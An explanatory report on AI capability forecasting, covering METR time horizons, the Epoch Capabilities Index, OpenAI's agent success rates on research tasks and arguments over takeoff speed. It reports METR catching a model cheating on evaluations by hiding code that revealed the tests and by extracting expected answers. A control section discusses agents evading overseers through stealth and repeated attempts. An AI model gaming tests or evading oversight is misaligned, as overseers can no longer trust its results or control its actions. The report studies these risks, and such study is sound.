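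The choice between the 50 and 80 percent horizons also changes how fast progress seems to be. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Within about three months, the record at 50 percent more than doubled, while Opus 4.5's horizon at 80 percent was two minutes longer than GPT-5's.

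Some of that gap may come from how the curve is fitted. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's failures on a few very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and can raise the 50 percent horizon. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum discussion of the Opus 4.5 result, includes a guess that Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was closer to 190–210 minutes and its 80 percent horizon about 29 minutes.

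### The series and its doubling time

Lee lists METR's 50 percent horizons for a series of leading models. The last column gives the doubling time implied by each pair of neighbouring rows.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 7.1 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
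| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The horizon grew more than 20,000-fold in seven years. Its growth seems to have sped up around the end of 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

METR's own estimates use many more models than these five. The 2025 study put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. In January, METR (2026) published a new version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or longer instead of 14. For models released since 2024, it found a doubling time of 89 days. The two figures are consistent because the first is an average over six years and the second covers only the latest and fastest growth.

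In the spring of 2026, models began to reach the limit of what the task suite could measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, and that METR warned that measurements at that level are noisy. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new results on public models on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgment, on which the models did worse than on coding. The human times for the new long tasks are estimated rather than measured, which adds error.

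*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on the new suite that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is a little slower than January's estimate of 89 days, but both estimates are so uncertain that the difference probably means little. The November figure does make it less likely that the fast growth since 2024 came only from the choice of tasks in the old suite.

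Small differences between doubling times become very large differences in forecasts. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the three estimates give:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 hours | 172 hours |
| 3.6 months | 161 hours | 1,630 hours |
| 89 days | 275 hours | 4,710 hours |

Assuming a 40-hour week, the two-year figures equal about one month, about ten months and more than two years of work. All three rates come from the same research group and broadly the same method, so a claim that capability is following METR's curve could mean any of these forecasts.

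### A single score from many benchmarks

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if it is neither much too easy nor much too hard for them. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to address this problem, which METR avoids by timing how long people take to do tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI lists 35 percent for Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87 percent for Grok 4 in July 2025. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so models much weaker than Claude 2 would all have scored near 25 percent. Models much stronger than Grok 4 all score near the top.

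Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, stitched benchmarks together with a statistical model. Each AI system gets one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, D, and another, a, for how sharply its scores rise. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

which is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. Suppose that a is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 100 and 120. A model with a capability of 90 should score 27 percent on the easier one and 5 percent on the harder. A model at 110 should score 73 and 27 percent, and one at 130 should score 95 and 73 percent. In practice nobody knows the capabilities or the difficulties beforehand. Software searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the scores at once. Models that have taken both tests tie the two together, so two models can be compared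 even if they never took the same test.

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 scores higher on software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. A single index averages over such differences, so a person worried about one dangerous skill would want the separate scores.

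The ECI also rose faster after about April 2024. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability, including the ECI, and found it clearly in several, around the time reasoning models appeared. It warns that the finding may not generalize, because the measures with a long enough history lean towards programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning.

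Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI keeps an internal version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points. These rates agree fairly well with METR's, but the agreement isn't fully independent evidence because ECI and the time horizon both rest largely on tasks with checkable answers.

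The same rule shows that whether progress looks exponential depends on the unit. Progress since 2024 has been close to linear in ECI points, but the same progress is exponential in hours of human work. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no scale for AI capability has a unit that always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. If he is right, the shape of the curve is partly a matter of convention. The order of the models and the date on which a model first passes a particular test don't depend on that convention, so forecasts of those are better founded than claims about whether capability "really" accelerates.

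### Where the measurements run out

METR's estimates become much less certain when a model starts to solve the hardest tasks. On MMLU, a strong model's score levels off near the maximum. METR, however, estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls below half, and there is little data to locate that point if the model fails few of the long tasks. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 hours or to 20.

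An interval that wide could account for most of the apparent acceleration. The doubling time between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 was about eight months if the true horizon was 5 hours, but about six weeks if it was 66 hours.

The suite had few tasks at some lengths even before the best models reached its upper end. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six of the samples in the original suite fell between two and four hours, and that most of those came from cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained a model on such contests could have lengthened its horizon without making it better at anything else. The tasks that METR added in January 2026 narrowed the intervals for recent models, but adding more gets expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing a person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs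 to do it.

Critics also question the human times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's sample of human testers was very small and drawn from its own circle. Naam adds that METR timed generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Such an error would seriously distort the level of the curve, but not necessarily its slope. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would shrink tenfold and the doubling time would stay the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach each horizon about a year later than the curve shows. The slope would also be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, which seems quite possible, since a newcomer to a field loses more time on a project of several days than on a question about syntax.

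Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before OpenAI released it, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

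The measured horizon depends heavily on how testers count runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 long tasks, five of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60 percent if the cheated runs count as successes, 35 percent if they count as failures, and 47 percent (7 of 15) if the testers discard them. The 50 percent horizon is therefore longer than these tasks under the first rule and shorter under the other two. None of the three rules is obviously correct. For example, counting a cheated run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly.

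### Did earlier forecasts come true?

If AI capability follows a known curve, extending that curve from an earlier date should give a roughly correct forecast. In March 2025, the known curve showed time horizons doubling every seven months. At that rate, o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 would grow to 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its very wide interval, 5 hours, was nearly double the forecast.

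Forecasters could have predicted the direction of progress but not its rate. A forecaster who assumed 3.6 months would have expected about 10 hours, which is very close to the actual result. But a trend fitted to a few recent models is usually less reliable, because a couple of unusual results can skew it, so a cautious forecaster would have had good reason to prefer the six-year average.

In April 2026, Lee calculated that if task length kept doubling every six or seven months, models would complete week-long tasks some time in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. Faisal reports that models were already completing week-long tasks by November 2026, again earlier than projected. The comparison is loose because the new suite isn't the one Lee had in mind.

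These extrapolations were too slow. The best-known forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. One of its curves assumed that each doubling would come faster than the one before. A commenter in tdo's thread read a value of 4 hours off this curve for the 80 percent horizon at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes, so the curve was too high by a factor of nine. Another commenter checked SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software. The best score was about 64 percent when the scenario came out, and *AI 2027* predicted 85 percent by the end of August. The actual score was 75 percent, so the gain was about half of what was predicted.

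On a steep curve, a ninefold gap between forecast and measurement can amount to a short delay. Naam's version of METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours for 80 percent success in early 2026, only months after the scenario's date. Real ability is unlikely to have grown ninefold so quickly, so noise and the change of suite in January probably account for part of the catching up. By this measure, progress has since fallen behind the scenario again. According to Naam, the scenario's fast version predicted that by November 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months, against a measured figure of about a week.

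*AI 2027* looks too cautious on another measure, how much AI systems speed up AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this speed-up several months ahead of the scenario. He bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for this finding. Progress was therefore behind a scenario written only 19 months earlier on task length, but ahead of it on the speed-up of research.

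Forecasters also change their predictions substantially. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, writing in November 2026 that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Others shortened their forecasts in the same weeks, and thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of them were only making updates they should have made earlier. He also explains that such swings are mathematically expected, because when growth is exponential, a small change in the assumed acceleration can greatly shift the predicted date of an event. If one report can change expert forecasts this much, the earlier forecasts can't have been based on a growth curve that anyone knew well.

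### Can the inputs keep growing?

Developers have been spending far more on computation, data and staff each year, and anyone who extrapolates AI progress over time assumes that they will continue to do so.

*Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) described two ways in which progress might stall. Investors might withdraw if AI companies failed to make substantial profits, since steady gains in capability require ever more expensive computation. Or language models might turn out to be the wrong approach for important tasks, and the field would lose time switching to another. Neither had happened by November 2026. The measured trends show no plateau, and investors had just given Anthropic what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster stock market debut. Investors could still withdraw later, because the debut reflects expected profits rather than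 actual ones.

The more specific argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 results, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable fraction of spending on computation.

To see why the fraction matters, suppose a developer uses 99 units of computation for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold, to 10 units, raises the total from 100 to 109, or 9 percent. A second tenfold increase, to 100, raises the total by 83 percent, to 199. A third, to 1,000, raises it to 1,099, more than five times the previous total. If each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, the first takes little extra computation, but the third needs a new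 generation of data centres. Growth driven by the early increases can't continue at the same rate unless total computation starts to grow much faster.

The argument is sound within its limits, but its timing is uncertain. A doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. The forecast could still come true in 2027. Much also depends on whether spending is the main cause of the gains. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed that the improvements of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, which suggested to them that developers still had clever techniques left to find. Naam, however, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from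 AI systems helping with the research.

A slowdown would not necessarily make the following years safer or easier to predict. Leicht expected any plateau to be temporary, and he pointed out that chips would keep getting cheaper while it lasted. When a new method arrived, developers could immediately apply the added computing power to it. Businesses that had built AI into their work during the plateau would also adopt the new systems much faster than they adopted the first chatbots. Policymakers who had heard urgent warnings before the plateau would be less inclined to believe the next ones.

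## Does progress on tests carry over to real work?

Time horizons and capability indices come from tests, and critics object that tests are easier than the work they represent. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, a task often depends on other tasks and other people. The goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

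METR acknowledged much of this in its 2025 study, and Witkin quotes the study's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Software scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents. Few require the model to conserve a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

Training probably widens the gap between test scores and performance at real work, because reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If developers train and test models on the same kind of task, test scores can rise faster than ability at other work.

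### Agents on OpenAI's own research tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. Under the method described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by difficulty, based on the estimated time a person would have needed, and left out any task whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

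A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, counted the tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. Their performance on real work is therefore also rising quickly, though from a much lower level than their test scores.

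Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. iXBT also reports 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

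How easily software can check the result doesn't fully explain this pattern. Code for running models is fairly easy to test, yet it has the lowest rate. It has to fit into a large system that other people keep changing, so Lee's point about self-contained tasks may matter more here than his point about easy checking.

OpenAI warns that part of the increase since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The September report found that researchers were using agents more for monitoring and technical help. Such a shift could have a large effect. For example, if agents succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of coding tasks, and monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, with coding making up the rest,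 the overall success rate rises from 36 to 52 percent with no improvement in the agents.

The published figures could also understate the agents' improvement. The same report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, and the tasks in each group may have become harder in ways that the time estimate misses.

How OpenAI counts success probably also affects the level. Leaving out uncertain outcomes removes many open-ended tasks, on which agents may do worse. But a researcher who steps in early to save time may interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Nobody steps in during a METR test, so these interruptions make real work look harder by comparison.

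An AI system that succeeds less than half the time can still be very useful to people who can check its results. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. These were hypothetical choices by people whose employer makes the product. The researchers' actual behavior is better evidence. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with technical problems saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them.

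### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used these figures to argue against the benchmark curves. He calculated the 80 percent horizon for real research tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and it covers a single period. Based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one would expect horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the ones Naam calculated.

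He also argues that the gap is growing. By his account, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If performance on real work improved as fast as test scores, a 33-fold gap would put it only about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. If it improves much more slowly, the benchmark curve will predict it less accurately each month.

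As a rough check, the table below shows METR's formula fitted to OpenAI's published percentages. The fit uses one task length for each of the two groups, the geometric midpoint of its range, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the first and 5 hours 39 minutes for the second.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
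| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | 4 months |

The October figure for 80 percent matches Naam's, but partly by luck, because he adjusted his figure upwards and this calculation makes no adjustment. The last column shows that performance on real work at 35 or 50 percent success has improved almost as fast as METR's test results, which double about every 3.6 months, and that progress looks slow only at 80 percent.

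That slow rate is also the least certain number in the table, because it comes from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 14 percent instead of 13, the 80 percent horizon would have started at 9 minutes and doubled in under eight months. Naam's evidence for a slowdown comes from OpenAI's monthly series rather than these four percentages, but it still covers only four months.

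Some failures are unrelated to task difficulty, and they affect the 80 percent horizon most. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or one of the agent's tools may break. If one run in ten fails for such reasons, even a perfect agent succeeds only 90 percent of the time. Correcting for that would raise the October horizon in the table from 16 minutes to 32. Naam had already made a similar adjustment to get 16 minutes, and he says his overall conclusions don't depend much on its size. That seems right for the level of the horizon, since the expected horizon would be more than 16 times as long as his figure even if his figure were doubled.

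Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect. If some tasks labelled as 15 minutes would really take a person two hours, agents will fail at many of them. This flattens the measured curve and shortens the 80 percent horizon, but it changes the 50 percent horizon much less, so the 50 percent horizon is probably the fairer comparison. It is a little over two hours on OpenAI's tasks and about a working week on METR's new suite, which is still a gap of about eighteenfold.

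A more serious problem with the comparison is that the human times may refer to different people. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own specialists, who might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, a task OpenAI lists as 16 minutes might take METR's testers 160 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Naam correctly replies that the gaps exceed tenfold, but the remaining threefold gap is less than two doublings, or about half a year of progress at METR's rate. Because ten is the top of the range, the true gap is probably larger.

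Test results can also understate what agents do in practice. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR staff member, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a giant game to a new platform, projects that would take one person many weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect, but better than their measured time horizons suggested. All the projects were very well specified; a compiler, for example, either translates a program correctly or it doesn't. METR's June 2026 progress report found the same pattern inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment.

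A single time horizon for "real work" may be as misleading as one for tests. The same agents can complete a month-long project when every step has a clear check, but can fail at a half-hour request that depends on knowing what a colleague meant.

### Tasks that require judgment

METR has started to test judgment directly. Newsroom America describes two tasks from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

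The models are still improving at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was useful, so the bar must be set below usefulness. Such ratings can show that models have improved, but not how soon they will produce a design that someone wants to use.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued for more realistic tests, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he said researchers need to do much more work to understand this fully. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. Human graders are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and their standards may shift as they see better work. Researchers therefore have no trend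 to extrapolate for the abilities that tests cover worst.

The best evidence on real work at Anthropic is not public either, because the company redacted most of it from METR's assessment. Naam's case therefore rests on evidence from two companies, and Anthropic's agents could be doing better or worse.

### Finished tasks and finished products

Even when agents succeed at individual tasks, an organisation may not produce much more. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program. If AI triples the speed of coding and the rest takes as long as before, a team can release only 29 percent more programs. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and persuade people to adopt it.

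OpenAI's researchers may face the same problem. By August they were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but their computing power had also grown, and more experiments do not necessarily lead to more discoveries. OpenAI notes that the tasks AI can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the new bottlenecks.

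Bottlenecks of this kind limit the economic effects of AI more than its capability. An agent that writes excellent code will add little to the output of a company with slow reviewers. Low output is therefore weak evidence that agents would do poorly at tasks without such bottlenecks, and some harmful tasks have few of them.

### What the gap means for control

The evidence that AI agents perform worse at real work than on tests is much stronger than the evidence that they improve more slowly at it. OpenAI's agents handle far shorter tasks at work than their test scores suggest, and differences in how people estimate the time a human would need probably don't explain the whole gap. But at moderate success rates, their performance on real tasks has been improving nearly as fast as their test scores. If this continues, the gap delays highly capable performance at real work by months or a couple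 of years.

For control, it also matters which tasks show a gap between test scores and real-world performance. Finding a weakness in a computer system is easy to verify, because an attack either gets in or it doesn't. METR's June report lists this among the tasks agents do well, so test scores may be a fairly good guide to how well they can break into computers. The report found agents significantly weaker at stealth and at modelling what an adversary will do. An agent would need both to evade its overseers for long, so for now the gap probably offers more protection against lasting deception than against a break-in.

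Low reliability protects people when harm requires a long series of successes. An agent that fails at many half-hour tasks is unlikely to carry out a plan that takes weeks and must never attract attention. Low reliability protects people much less if the agent can try again. An agent with a 35 percent chance of success will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 73 percent of the time, so the protection depends on someone noticing the first failure.

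An agent can also do harm by failing. If it misunderstands a request, it may delete the wrong files, and even rare mistakes happen often when agents are used heavily. By October, agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher per day. If a company with 1,000 researchers used agents at that rate, and they made a damaging mistake in one of every thousand workdays, it would have nearly six such mistakes a day.

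Unreliable agents are also difficult to supervise. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple. A supervisor can't assume that an agent that has just done a hard task will manage an easy one. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take considerable human effort to correct. A reviewer who checks only what looks doubtful will miss some of these mistakes. Agent reviewers would help only if they failed on different cases from the agents they were checking.

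## Could progress jump or speed up as AI takes over AI research?

People did nearly all the research behind the trends described so far. As AI systems take over more of it, the pace of research will depend partly on how capable those systems are, so a curve fitted to earlier years could become badly wrong. Progress might jump, with one system far more capable than any before it. It might also speed up without a jump, with each system only slightly better than the last but arriving sooner.

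### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of the case for a jump in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), relying heavily on human evolution. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, and the two lineages separated only about six or seven million years ago. Yet only humans have built cities and flown to the Moon. A modest change in brain design seems to have made an enormous difference in ability, and Yudkowsky expects that a modest change in the design of an AI system could do the same.

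He also thinks AI research may be missing a crucial insight, and that progress could be abrupt once someone finds it. One of his comparisons is with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in 1942. The reaction died away as long as each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly less than one further split, but it grew by itself once that average rose slightly above one. AI research would behave similarly if each improvement by AI systems led to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

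AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He expects that before anyone builds a system that is extremely good at a valuable task, someone will build one that is fairly good at it. Many companies are competing, and even a mediocre version is worth money, so developers make the easy improvements early. A jump would require all of them to have overlooked a large improvement that was within reach. Such an oversight is most likely in fields where few people work, and many people now work on AI.

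Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not technology. Our ancestors may have been bad at accumulating knowledge because selection had not yet strongly favoured it, which left many easy gains for later. AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to build useful systems all along. This is a good reply, but it works best for abilities that developers can measure. They train and test mainly on tasks that software can check, so an ability outside those tasks could lag for years and then catch up quickly.

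Gradual change in Christiano's sense could still be very fast. He defined it as world economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the present growth rate of about 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that a four-year doubling would come first as a warning, because regulation and slow institutions could keep earlier AI systems from having much effect on the economy.

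Christiano and Yudkowsky rarely found a prediction on which they clearly differed. In early 2022 they recorded one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Christiano gave an AI system an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had given the result about twice the probability Christiano had. Both had thought it unlikely.

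### How often have other technologies jumped?

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, looked for jumps in 37 technological trends, including the length of bridges, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. For each trend, the researchers fitted a curve to past records and calculated when the curve would have reached the new record. They measured a jump by how many years early the new record came. If the longest bridge span had been growing by 2 metres a year and a new bridge beat the record by 300 metres, that would be a jump of 150 years.

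The researchers found ten events that were clear jumps of more than a century of progress on at least one measure. The most extreme was the development of nuclear weapons, which produced a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. But nuclear weapons produced no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, so whether a technology jumps can depend on the measure.

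The group had picked some of the 37 trends because people suspected a jump in them, so the ten events probably overstate how common jumps are. The trends also cover decades or centuries, so the chance of a jump in any one year is small. AI Impacts had already concluded in 2018 that no argument it had examined gave good reason to put the chance of a large jump in AI above this very low base rate.

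The same method gives a jump of only about five months of progress for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most striking recent AI systems. Anthropic calculated that its models' best scores on its internal capability index had been rising by 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend line.

Measuring jumps in years can be misleading for a trend as steep as the recent one in AI, though it is reasonable for bridges. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon, a system only one year ahead of schedule would complete tasks ten times as long as expected. AI Impacts would hardly count that as a jump, but it might matter a great deal to the people trying to control the system. The low base rate of jumps is therefore good evidence against a leap of a century's progress, but weaker evidence against one large enough to catch a safety team unprepared.

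### A simple model of the feedback

The feedback that Good described can also speed up progress, even if no insight is missing and there is no jump. A simple model shows when this happens.

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed set of computers can do. When it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays the same. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

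For efficiency to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But after each doubling, there are twice as many AI researchers to supply that effort. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

| r | Factor per doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
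|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 39 months | 174 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 2 weeks | 3.3 years |

When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of AI researchers, and progress slows down. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and any number of doublings would fit within a fixed period, which is 9.2 years for r = 1.2. No real system can double forever, so r would have to fall as software approached the best that the computers could run.

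In the row for r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before. A person watching month by month would see steady improvement with no sudden leap. Yet after ten doublings, efficiency would have risen about a thousandfold in just over six years. Christiano's gradual progress and Good's explosion can both correctly describe that row.

### How large is r?

Researchers have estimated r by comparing past gains in software with the effort that went into them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that AI systems doing the research would compress more than three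 years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into that time.

A range that wide includes both explosive growth and a slowdown. The estimates are rough because nobody has a complete record of past research effort, and because it is hard to separate gains due to ideas from gains due to larger computers. All the data also come from research done by people, so r may be different when AI systems do the research.

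The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case against feedback of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't provided it. He points out that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with many stages can go only as fast as its slowest stage, and that physical resources are limited. He adds that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have gained a roughly constant number of rating points from each doubling of computing power.

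It is well established that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1. Thorstad draws on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the usual growth in the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors doubled roughly 20 times over the same period, so r for chips was about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but growth would still accelerate if better chips did the research. For productivity in the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3 by the same economists' figures, so it depends heavily on the field.

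Thorstad's point about chess ratings is harder to answer. In the model, doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research, but ten mediocre researchers may not achieve as much as one excellent researcher, just as many weak chess players together don't match a grandmaster. If a thousandfold gain in efficiency gives an AI system only a little more insight, the feedback could be strong by the model's measure but speed up progress little in practice.

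### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A company that doubles its researchers without adding computers may just have more experiments waiting to run.

The model can include this with one more number, a, between 0 and 1, such that twice as many AI researchers sharing the same computers produce 2^a times as much research. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. If a is 0.5, twice the researchers produce only 41 percent more research. With r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26 percent longer than the last, whereas it would take 11 percent less time if twice the researchers produced twice the research. With a at 0.5, progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

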